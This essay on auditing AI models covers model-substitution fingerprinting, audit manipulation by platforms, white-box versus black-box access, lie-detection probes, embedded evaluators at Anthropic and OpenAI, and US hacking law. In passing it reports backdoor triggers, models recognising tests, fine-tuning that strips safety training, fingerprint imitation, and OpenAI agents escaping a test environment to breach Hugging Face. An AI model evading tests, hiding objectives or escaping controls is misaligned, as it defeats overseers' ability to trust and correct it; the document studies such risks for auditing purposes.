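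*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a method that identifies a language model by the random digits it produces. Language models are bad at generating random numbers, and the patterns in their digits differ from model to model. The auditor requests short strings of random digits from the official model and likely substitutes, then trains a classifier on features such as how often one digit follows another. The classifier can often identify which model answered a request. The paper mentions a shadow endpoint that was presented as GPT-5 but had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model.

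IRIS is so sensitive that it distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of companies hosting the same open model. An auditor who took the reference from one honest host could therefore wrongly accuse another of serving a different model.

| Test | Trusted reference | Size and reported cost | Detection when only a share of answers comes from a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Answers from the genuine model | 200 to 250 queries, under $1 | 21% to 63%, averaged over all shares, for 4-bit copies |
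| Rank-based uniformity test | The model's weights | 100 queries | 39% to 64%, averaged over all shares, for 4-bit copies |
| KBF | The official API | About 100 to 700 questions, up to $0.67 | 95% at shares between 15% and 55%, depending on the substitute, with two rounds of questions |
| IRIS | The official API and samples from likely substitutes | 80 queries | 85% at a share of 30%, for the four-fifths of model pairs it separates well |
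| API-TAIL | The model's weights | 200 queries, under $0.16 plus 2 to 8 minutes on a graphics chip | At least 69% at a share of 10%, in 13 of 16 settings |

The rows don't rank the tests, because each team chose its own models and substitutes. Teams also tend to get worse results from a rival's test than the rival does. For example, Fang and colleagues found that IRIS raised false alarms in 4 of 16 tests where no model had been substituted, while Zhang, Zhang and Qin report a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. A comparison by someone who hasn't invented a test would be more useful than another new method.

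### When only some answers come from a cheaper model

A provider can save money with less risk of detection by sending only some requests to the cheaper model. Suppose the true model answers a probe question correctly 90% of the time and the cheap one 30%. If 10% of requests go to the cheap model, the overall success rate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%, which the auditor has to distinguish from 90%.

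Let *p*₀ be the honest rate and *p*₁ the rate under substitution. For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching the substitution, the number of calls is roughly

*n* = {[1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))] / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)}²

With *p*₀ = 0.90 and *p*₁ = 0.84, this comes to about 180 calls. If the provider substitutes on only 50% of requests, the success rate is 87% and the auditor needs about 670 calls. At 10%, the auditor needs nearly 16,000. The number of calls needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the share of requests substituted, because the gap between the two success rates shrinks in proportion to that share.

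The auditor can do better with a probe that draws out an answer the true model never gives, because seeing that answer once is enough to show substitution. If the cheap model gives it 60% of the time and handles 10% of requests, each call has a 6% chance of producing it, so about 26 calls give an 80% chance of seeing it. If the cheap model handles 5% of requests, the auditor needs about 53 calls, which is only twice as many.

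Zhang, Zhang and Qin prove that both patterns can occur and find that many pairs of commercial models come close to the one requiring fewer queries. In one analysis, IRIS needed about 64 queries to detect a 5% share and 32 to detect 10%. The test they recommend in practice still needs a number of queries that grows with the inverse square of the share, but it protects better against false alarms.

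An auditor who knows how the substitute behaves can also estimate its share. In the first example, the true model is wrong 10% of the time and the cheap one 70%. If the service is wrong 16% of the time, then

share = (16 − 10) / (70 − 10) = 10%

After 180 calls, the 95% interval for this estimate runs from about 1% to 19%, so the auditor may be fairly confident that some substitution is happening but have little idea how much. If the auditor doesn't know which model is the substitute, they can assume it is always wrong, which gives a minimum share of (16 − 10) / (100 − 10), or about 7%.

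All these figures rest on the assumption that the provider picks requests at random. Fang and colleagues warn that a provider might instead choose by topic, time of day or customer, in which case the share among the auditor's queries would be a poor guide to the share among all users' queries.

### Silent updates

If OpenAI changed the model behind its own API, a test that used that API as its reference would miss the change, because the reference would have changed too. The auditor would need answers saved before the change. Gao and colleagues point out that their test also works for this, using last month's answers as the reference for today's.

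The best-known study of such changes is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and first reported that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. The share of its programs that ran without editing had fallen from 52% to 10%. Many users took these results as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

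The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the first test was prime. A model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "not prime" would have scored zero, without either checking a single number. Many of the June programs had failed only because the model had put formatting marks around the code, which a person would delete. Chen and colleagues later added numbers that were not prime and found a smaller decline, from 84% to 51%.

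A change in behaviour is a problem for an auditor, even though the critics were right that it isn't the same as a loss of ability. A company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically would have found in June that much of that code no longer worked, and a fairness audit from March might no longer have described the product.

An auditor's record of the model's version is only useful if it is exact. A general model name can point to a new version overnight, so the auditor should use a dated name where the provider offers one and save the raw answers for later comparison. When a gateway connects to several hosts, the auditor should use the same one throughout. Fang and colleagues did this for their references and turned off automatic switching between hosts. They also create new questions for each version of a model.

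It is also worth sending a fixed set of prompts at the start and end of an audit and comparing the answers. This can only detect changes made during the audit, and it's harder to do in an app, where users often can't choose a dated version.

### Answers meant only for the auditor

Even when the right model is running, the provider may treat the auditor differently. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, define audit manipulation as a platform changing its answers to a regulator, but not its answers to other users, to pass an audit. They note that regulators currently have to warn platforms before an audit, which makes this easier.

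The demographic parity gap is especially easy to manipulate. In the earlier example of 400 résumés, a model recommended 248 under one name and 220 under the other. If the company knew which requests came from the auditor, it could close the gap by changing 28 rejections under the second name to recommendations, which is 3.5% of the 800 answers. None of the 28 new answers would look wrong on its own, and employers would still get the biased version.

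Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite two cases in which outsiders had misleading evidence about Meta. In one, researchers discovered inconsistencies in data that Meta had given them. In the other, critics found that Facebook's algorithm had behaved differently during a study than before it. These cases don't establish that Meta meant to deceive anyone, but they show that an auditor can be misled without noticing.

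Theorists have asked whether auditors could rule out manipulation by choosing their queries carefully. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) builds on a framework that Yan and Zhang proposed in 2022. In this framework, the platform can switch models after the audit, but the new model must give the same answers to the auditor's earlier queries, because the auditor might repeat them. The auditor also knows what type of model the platform uses.

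This restricts a simple model tightly. If a bank approves everyone above a certain income, a few queries near the cut-off nearly determine the rule. Any other cut-off that fits the answers would treat almost every applicant the same way, so the auditor can be sure that the bank has little room to change the rule.

A large model can memorise its answers to the audited applicants and treat everybody else differently. Godinot and colleagues prove that if a model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing queries gives better protection than picking them at random. If there are 5,000 possible applicants in each group and the auditor tests 200 from each, the platform can keep all 400 answers unchanged and still decide the other 96% of applications however it likes. Modern models are closer to this fully flexible case than to the bank's single cut-off, and Yan and Zhang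 tested their method only on simple models and small datasets.

The theorem concerns guarantees against a platform trying to cheat. Random queries still measure how the system behaved towards the auditor at the time. But the result is a strong argument for giving regulators more than black-box access, as Godinot and colleagues hoped it would be.

### What an auditor can do about it

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider auditors who already know the right answers to some cases. A platform that changes its answers to look fair may have to get some of those cases wrong. Suppose the auditor knows which of the 400 applicants are qualified and expects the model to misjudge 20 of them (5%) if the company doesn't change its answers. If the 28 applicants whom the company moved up under the second name were all unqualified, the errors would rise to 48, or 12%. An auditor who allowed an error rate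 of up to 10% would catch this, but one who allowed 15% would not.

The auditor has to keep the known cases private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a platform that knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest, so a public benchmark offers no protection. The auditor also needs to know how accurate an honest system would be. The method would miss the deception if the 28 people had been qualified, because the false answers given to the auditor would then be more accurate than the real ones.

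Auditors can also make it harder for the platform to recognize them. Zhu and colleagues' real conversations and Fang and colleagues' renewable questions both help, and Fang and colleagues found that their questions still worked after another model had rewritten them in ordinary language. Auditors can also spread their queries over time and across ordinary paid accounts, although the company usually knows a contracted evaluator's account. Disguised tests can still be fooled, and Zhang, Zhang and Qin mention a method for training a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's fingerprint.

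Comparing the auditor's answers with those users get is a more direct check. Volunteers could send some of the auditor's prompts from their own accounts, and the auditor could then run a model equality test on the two sets of answers, with the volunteers' set as the reference. If the sets differ, the auditor's account may be getting special treatment, or the volunteers' memories and settings may have changed the answers. Using fresh chats with memory switched off would remove much of that doubt. Auditors can also compare against donated conversations, but a long personal history is hard to reproduce.

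Cryptography could in principle prove which model produced an answer. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the company to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it then supplies a proof that those weights produced the answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

The main obstacle is speed. Gao and colleagues cite a system from 2022 that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image classifier. *zkLLM* (2024), by Sun, Li and Zhang, reported proofs in under 15 minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters, which is a great improvement but still much too slow for a chatbot. Special hardware that certifies which model it is running is faster, but everyone has to trust the hardware.

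Either method needs the company's cooperation and must cover users as well as auditors. If only the auditor gets proofs, the company can run the approved model for the auditor and another one for everyone else. A proof about the weights doesn't cover hidden instructions or filters unless the company commits to those too, and it doesn't establish whether the model is fair.

None of these defences deals with a model that recognises a test on its own. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges. A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily behave differently in one. But if it does, the audit may give a misleading picture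 of how the model treats its users, even if the provider is honest and the weights are the right ones.

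## What deeper access adds, and what it costs in independence

An auditor who sees only a system's answers can miss rare failures, and a dishonest company can fool that auditor with little risk. The obvious remedy is to examine the system's internals, but the company decides who gets that access and on what terms. An auditor who accepts those terms becomes a contracted evaluator and gives up some independence.

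### What a black-box audit misses

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, mainly because the results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. The extreme example is a backdoor, where someone trains a model to behave normally until it receives a particular trigger phrase. An auditor who doesn't know the phrase could ask a million questions without seeing anything wrong.

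An auditor with the model's weights can search more efficiently for inputs that make the model fail. They can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and adjust the input step by step. An auditor with black-box access has to guess, look at the answer and guess again. The calculation is harder for text than for images, because words can't change by tiny amounts, but researchers have found workable approximations. These often produce gibberish that no human tester would try.

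Outsiders can sometimes gain this advantage by working on an open model. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on an open model, whose weights they had, and then tried them on the commercial ones. An attack carries over only if the models share a weakness, so a failed attempt is poor evidence that the commercial model is safe.

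White-box access can also reveal abilities that a company has trained a model not to show. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a language model's safety training. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can therefore learn what a thief could do with stolen weights, or what a customer could do with the fine-tuning services that some companies sell.

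The paper's most ambitious claim is that white-box access can provide evidence that a failure won't happen, whereas queries can only find failures. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot adapts its answers to flatter each user's politics. Thousands of even-handed answers would not rule this out. But if a classifier trained on the model's internal activations could not distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, the model would have little basis for treating them differently. This is good evidence only if the classifier is good, since a weak one might miss a signal that the model uses. If the classifier could distinguish the two groups, that would prove less, because the activations can contain information about a user's politics that doesn't affect the answers.

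Outside-the-box access helps auditors answer other questions. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. Auditors can also use a company's own test results to decide where to look.

In 2021 Google told the EU that testing a system's inputs and outputs would always be a better way to verify its performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues reasonably call this claim unsubstantiated. It is harder to dismiss the more modest claim that the access an auditor needs depends on the question. A screening model harms job applicants through its outputs, so the outputs contain what a fairness audit needs. ProPublica measured COMPAS's error rates without seeing inside the system, and seeing inside would not have changed those rates.

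### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal and colleagues studied how much access an auditor needs, and whether more queries or computing power can make up for limited access. They trained neural networks, which they call probes, to act as auditors. They varied the probe's size, the number of queries it got and how much of the audited model it could see, and tested every combination.

At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the raw score or word probabilities behind the answer. Further levels added the model's hidden layers, one at a time, starting with the one closest to the output. A hidden layer holds the intermediate numbers a neural network calculates between its input and output.

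| | Estimating a fairness gap | Spotting manipulated answers | Spotting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 open-weight language models |
| Queries or transcripts | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | Between 100 and 3,000 for each language model |
| Size of the probe, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
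| What helped most | More queries and a larger probe | More access | Access to one hidden layer |

In the fairness task, the probe estimated a classifier's demographic parity gap. With a reasonably large probe, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries, while deeper access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. The small effect of deeper access makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, which are available to everyone.

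"Computing power" has a narrow meaning here. The largest probe had 200,000 parameters, tiny by current standards, and an auditor who subtracts one average from the other needs no probe. The experiment is therefore better evidence for auditors needing enough queries than for their needing powerful computers.

In the manipulation task, the company returns the model's response to an input other than the one the auditor submitted. With a loan model, for example, the auditor might ask about an applicant the model rejects, and the company might return the response for a similar applicant the model approves. The probe has to classify each response as honest or manipulated.

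Goyal and colleagues score the probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose a probe gives two honest responses scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and two manipulated ones 0.5 and 0.9. The manipulated response scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one honest and one manipulated response, so the probe's AUROC is 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

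Probes that saw only the predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of their size or how many queries they made. "Approved" is a plausible answer for either applicant, so on its own it does not reveal the swap. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer probably helps because it is closest to the input, which is what the company changed. Together, these average gains raise the AUROC to only about 0.69.

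Black-box auditors may still be able to detect manipulation despite the score of 0.50. The probe had no independent record of the right answers to check against, but an auditor with a private set of known cases may notice when too many of them come back wrong. An auditor who held the weights would not need a probe, because they could run the query themselves and compare the results. The experiment covers the cases in between, where the auditor relies on the company to send the internal numbers. The company could fake those too, but Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing an answer, because the faked numbers would have to be consistent across several layers.

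The lie-detection task used transcripts from four language models with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. In the transcripts, the models said whether simple statements were true, and sometimes they were told to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer that it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

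Probes trained on 3,000 transcripts scored 0.90 without access to hidden layers and 0.98 with access to one. With that one layer, probes needed only 100 transcripts to score 0.92. Deeper layers added 0.01 or less on average. Full access helped much more with Mistral's model, on which text-only probes scored 0.78, than with Google's Gemma, on which they scored 0.91. A rule that required the same access for every model would give some auditors more than they need and others less.

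A score of 0.98 is also less useful than it sounds when lies are rare. If the suspicion scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of the same width, an auditor who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate would catch about 72% of the lies. In 10,000 replies containing 100 lies, the auditor would flag about 72 lies and 99 honest replies.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they weren't trained on, such as a model denying that it knows something when the user has harmful intentions. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. Extra training data often made the results worse, and extra access sometimes did too. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may partly have learned to recognise the traces that an instruction to deceive leaves in the model's activations,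 rather than lying itself. This is a serious problem for auditors, who mostly need to detect lies that nobody told the model to tell.

These experiments differ considerably from a real audit. The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks had only five inputs each and learned from synthetic data. The language models were real, but they had open weights, and the transcripts came from a benchmark. Many of the reported scores are the best of 64 runs, chosen on the test data, so an auditor with one attempt should expect to do somewhat worse. The study is good evidence that the value of access depends on the task, but its exact figures may not apply to commercial models.

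The research on language models that Goyal and colleagues cite is mixed on how much deeper access helps. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered an objective that researchers had planted in it, while a team with only API access did not. Another study found that white-box deception detectors were only slightly better than black-box ones. Training data may explain some of the difference between these results, since it can contain direct evidence of why a model behaves as it does. None of Goyal and colleagues' probes had access to training data.

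### Two ladders of access

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models refers to "appropriate" access without defining it in practical terms. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access that they think match the code's standards of "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative" methods.

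| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Queries, the model's written reasoning, versions without safety training, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, direct access to the filters |
| Information | Standing instructions, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests | How the company ran its tests, technical settings | Full test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data |
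| Time | At least 20 working days | No fixed addition | More than 20 working days |

Charnock and colleagues call AL1 black-box access, but it allows far more than an external auditor can usually do. Evaluators with AL1 can switch off a chatbot's filters and question a version that has had no safety training, which members of the public can't do. Companies have not always provided even this much. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had less than a week, which is long enough to run existing tests but usually too short to design new ones or repeat those that failed.

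Charnock and colleagues doubt that different kinds of access can replace one another, whereas Goyal and colleagues found that they sometimes can. These views can be reconciled, because more queries can make an estimate of a fairness gap more precise but may never uncover a backdoor with an unknown trigger. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that word probabilities can partly make up for a short evaluation by giving more precise results from fewer samples.

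In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) determine what access an audit needs from how much confidence it should provide. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of a chatbot can still miss a riskier model that the company uses internally, or a weakness in how it stores its model weights. They use the term "abstraction error" for treating one part as if it represented the whole.

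| Assurance level | Typical audit | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks with API access and some private information | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months with grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
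| AAL-3, high | Several years with white-box access and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, including of hardware, and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for companies with advanced models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, and they describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which evaluate AI models and would benefit if companies adopted the plan.

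The ladder's most useful feature is that its independence rules get stricter as access deepens. An AAL-1 auditor only has to disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, auditors also need several sources of income and must wait before moving between auditing and the industry. At AAL-3, funding must come from someone other than the company, and an oversight body must receive the unredacted report. These rules matter because an auditor who spends years inside one company, at its expense, has a lot to lose by offending it.

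### Trade secrets, security and staff time

Companies have reasons for limiting evaluators' access, and some are good. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out the security risks of such access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. They consulted 39 experts and rated seven kinds of access against risks such as model theft and accidental exposure. Google supported the project.

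According to their matrix, the ability to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access, because an intruder could use it to remove safety controls or insert a backdoor. Read-only access to the weights carries a high risk of theft. Ordinary queries are among the safest, but they can still help a competitor train an imitation of the model. Stolen passwords and accounts left open after an evaluation increase the danger at every level of access.

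The ratings are expert judgements about what could go wrong. They don't measure how often evaluators have caused harm, and most of the report's examples don't involve audits. The closest example is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

Even limited access can reveal trade secrets. A language model calculates a score for every possible next word from the numbers in its last hidden layer. An evaluator who collects full sets of these scores for enough prompts can work out how many independent quantities produced them, which is the width of that layer. Researchers have used related methods to recover part of a commercial model. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising outsiders also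 takes up employees' time and can delay a release.

A company can reduce the risk of leaks by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting the evaluator run white-box tests through a special interface. It can also give the evaluator a mock version of the model and data for developing a test, then run the test on the real version itself. Neither method is entirely safe, because a test's output can leak information about the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

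When remote access is too risky, evaluators can work at the company's offices on its computers, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person. Non-disclosure agreements and accounts that expire automatically also reduce the risk, and a single contact person at the company can reduce the burden on its staff. Casper and colleagues add that auditors may be a smaller risk than the company's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

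Some tools let an evaluator test a company's model without seeing its weights or showing the company the test questions. One is a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer where the test runs. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this with software called PySyft, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

These measures address security risks much better than they address a company's wish to avoid embarrassment. A company may also want to withhold a finding because it would upset customers or help someone sue, and it can call that finding "confidential" as easily as a trade secret. An enclave provides no way to decide whether the label is justified.

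### Six days at OpenAI

In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the terms of the only external investigation, whose report METR published in August. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions the two sides had agreed on beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

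Eighteen person-days is very little for an incident of this kind. The EU code treats 20 working days as appropriate for most planned evaluations, and those usually involve a whole team. A fixed list of questions makes an investigation quicker and protects unrelated secrets, but investigators then have no right to follow up on unexpected findings. Without access to the model, they also could not repeat the events under different conditions to learn which ones affected the outcome.

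The investigation was still useful because without it the public would have had to rely entirely on OpenAI and Hugging Face for an account of what happened. But its conclusions can cover only the questions OpenAI accepted, so finding no problem within that scope would not show that there was none outside it.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The breach strengthened the case for admitting evaluators before something goes wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. These are good reasons to let evaluators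 observe ordinary work, although Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it provides such evaluators.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, soon made a similar pledge. Both companies also signed a White House accord committing them to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

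Anthropic acted first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit, had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

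A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

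| Evaluators | Access | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators of the Hugging Face breach, at OpenAI | Three people, six days, seven agreed questions | Could redact any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access, ongoing | Can require redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months, agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
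| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, reviewing internal alignment tests | Can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised. He had offered "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

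Still, access has improved quickly. In January, Charnock and colleagues could find no leading company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 working days. Apollo had four months at OpenAI, about four times as long. Apollo also won the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it considers essential. Such explanations reveal none of OpenAI's trade secrets, and they let readers judge whether the evaluators looked for a problem and found none or had no chance to look.

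### Conclusions that outsiders cannot check

Deeper access can make a report harder to check, as METR's work in 2026 shows. Early that year, METR examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it identifies, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

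In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR set out to assess how far AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster.

METR had the valuable right to publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the kinds of evidence affected. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same documents, and readers cannot find out. Anyone who doubts a black-box audit, by contrast, can buy access and repeat the test, at least until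 the company changes the model.

So readers of a report like this have to trust the evaluator, whose independence therefore matters more than that of an auditor who publishes every query. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules that apply to accountants.

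Social ties don't show that METR softened its findings, and an evaluator that wanted to protect Anthropic would have had little reason to point out the redactions. Gyges's point about authority is stronger. A bank supervisor works for the state, so the bank can't dismiss the supervisor after a critical report. Anthropic invited METR and can presumably end the arrangement, and an evaluator that hopes to keep its access may be more careful about what it writes. This pressure exists even if no money changes hands and everyone acts in good faith. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it, but an evaluator can also come to depend on access.

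Auditors without inside access can't find out whether a company ignored its own test results, or whether a model that it uses only internally has tried to escape its controls. Weakening the company's hold over evaluators is therefore a better way to protect their independence than keeping them out. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent mediators should settle disputes over access, and that auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. An oversight body that received the full report could also judge whether each redaction was justified.

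External auditors remain the better choice when the model's answers are the evidence, as in a test of whether a screening model treats two names alike. They can choose the question without asking permission and publish all their data. Generous query limits and a promise that the company won't close their accounts would help them more than access to the weights. Evaluators inside the company could help by confirming that the public uses the same model the external auditors tested. Brundage and colleagues include a check of this kind at AAL-2, and the evaluators could report the result without revealing a trade secret.

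## The law on outside auditing

An external auditor can open an account without asking the company's permission, but must accept its terms of service, a contract that often forbids what an audit requires. The ACLU's summary of *Sandvig v. Barr*, a case it brought, lists some common prohibitions, all of which a sock-puppet audit can easily break: recording information from the site, creating several accounts and giving false information.

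AI companies also restrict what their customers may ask a model to produce. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the research that exposes weaknesses in their models, such as attempts to get round a chatbot's safety rules. An auditor who asks a chatbot for instructions for making a weapon can break these terms even if the purpose is to test whether it refuses. A name-swap test is less likely to break them, because an invented résumé is harmless.

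A company that objects to an audit can close the auditor's account or sue. American auditors have also had to worry about prosecution, although two court decisions have made it much less likely.

### Whether breaking the terms is a crime

The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. If breaking a website's terms counted as unauthorised access, the site's owner could make an auditing method a crime by banning it in those terms.

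Christian Sandvig, who had set out five designs for auditing platforms in 2014, challenged the law in June 2016 with three other academics and the publisher of *The Intercept*. By 2020 only the computer scientists Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove still had live claims. They planned to post fictitious jobs on hiring websites, create fictitious applicants and check whether race, sex or age affected their rankings. They would label the postings and profiles as fictitious so that no real applicant wasted time on them, but the plan still broke the sites' rules against false information and fake accounts.

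The government replied that the researchers had little to fear. A senior Justice Department official did not expect a prosecution over such research but would not rule one out. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found the threat of prosecution credible enough to hear the case. It then held that merely violating a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA.

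The court distinguished a real barrier, such as a password, from a contractual condition. Terms of service are long, change often and are largely unread, so they give people poor warning of what might send them to prison. The court also worried about turning "each webmaster into his own legislature". When a criminal law is ambiguous, courts prefer the narrower reading, which here also avoided a difficult free speech question.

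That left Wilson and Mislove free to run their audit without fear of this law, but the court dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether they had a constitutional free-speech right to do so. It also noted that breaking the terms could still have civil consequences. The law firm ZwillGen (2020) pointed out that the decision does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia.

The Supreme Court took up the same law the following year, in a case unrelated to research. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money, although his department allowed searches only for police work. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) reports that the court ruled for him by six votes to three. The court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as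 a folder, but not by using the parts they are allowed to enter for a forbidden purpose.

This is now the law throughout the United States, and it protects auditors from some of the most worrying uses of the CFAA. If a company lets anyone query its model but forbids using the answers for research, an auditor who breaks that rule does not commit a federal hacking offence, because the law does not make an improper purpose a hacking offence.

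The Supreme Court described access as a gate that is either up or down, but in a footnote it declined to decide whether only technology can lower the gate or whether a contract can too. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an employer that forbids its staff to open the "games" folder on their computers. An employee who opens it might break the law even if the folder has no password, although other parts of the judgment suggest otherwise. It is also unclear how much difference a letter ordering someone to stop would make.

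This uncertainty matters more for chatbots than for public web pages. As Longpre and colleagues note, the leading models generally require an account, whereas a search engine does not. An auditor who opens a new account under a false name after the company has closed the first is in a weaker position than one who only broke a term of service, because the company can argue that it had revoked the auditor's access.

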